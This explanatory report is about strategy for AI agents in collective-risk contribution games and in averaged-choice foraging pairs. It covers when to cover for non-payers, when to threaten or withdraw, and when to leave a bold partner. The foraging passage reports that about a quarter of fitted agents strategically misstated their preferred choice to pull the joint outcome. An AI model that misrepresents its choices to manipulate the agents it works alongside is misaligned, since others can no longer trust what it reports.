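An agent can insist that other players contribute, or it can help cover their share. If one player never pays, the other five can still reach 120 by paying 24 units each. Each then keeps 16, far more than the average of 4 they would keep at a 90 per cent risk if nobody paid. With two non-payers, the other four would have to pay 30 each, leaving them with 10. At a 60 per cent risk, covering for even one non-payer gains the others nothing, because they would also average 16 if everyone stopped paying.

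When other players cover for a non-payer, it keeps all 40 of its units and has no reason to change. Threatening to stop paying could work, because the non-payer has the most savings to lose, but the threat has to come early. A player can pay at most 4 units per round, so a non-payer needs five rounds to contribute its full 20. If it has paid nothing after round six, it can contribute at most 16.

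The players in Huynh and colleagues' games couldn't send messages. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found, in an experiment with people, that groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind, but didn't change the behavior of committed free riders. An agent may therefore gain more by encouraging willing partners than by arguing with those that refuse to contribute.

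Insisting works differently when the outcome is the average of the players' choices. If a cautious forager wants step 3 and its partner chooses step 7, an honest choice of step 3 takes them to step 5, while choosing step 1 takes them to step 4. But the partner can bring them back to step 5 by choosing step 9. In Okada and colleagues' fitted model, about a quarter of the agents tended to pull away from the choice they expected their partner to make, compared with 18 per cent of people.

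The case for withdrawing usually gets weaker as the agent pays more. If a player in the collective-risk game still has *r* units of its 20 left to pay, and the group will fail without them, a risk-neutral player should continue when the chance that the others will finish is at least

(1 − *p*) × *r*/(20*p*).

At a 60 per cent risk, the chance of reaching the target must be at least 67 per cent before the first round to justify contributing, 33 per cent halfway through and 7 per cent before the last payment. An agent with serious doubts should therefore stay out at the start or stop early, rather than drop out near the end. Once the target is out of reach, it should stop immediately.

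Whether an agent should leave its pair depends on how the designer defines caution. The "averse" foragers earned 7.7 points per round alone and 15.9 with a bold partner, so an agent that aims for a high average score should stay. But the share of rounds with an attack rose from 15 per cent alone to 42 per cent with the partner. An agent that must keep attacks to at most 20 per cent of rounds should go back to foraging alone if the rules allow it.
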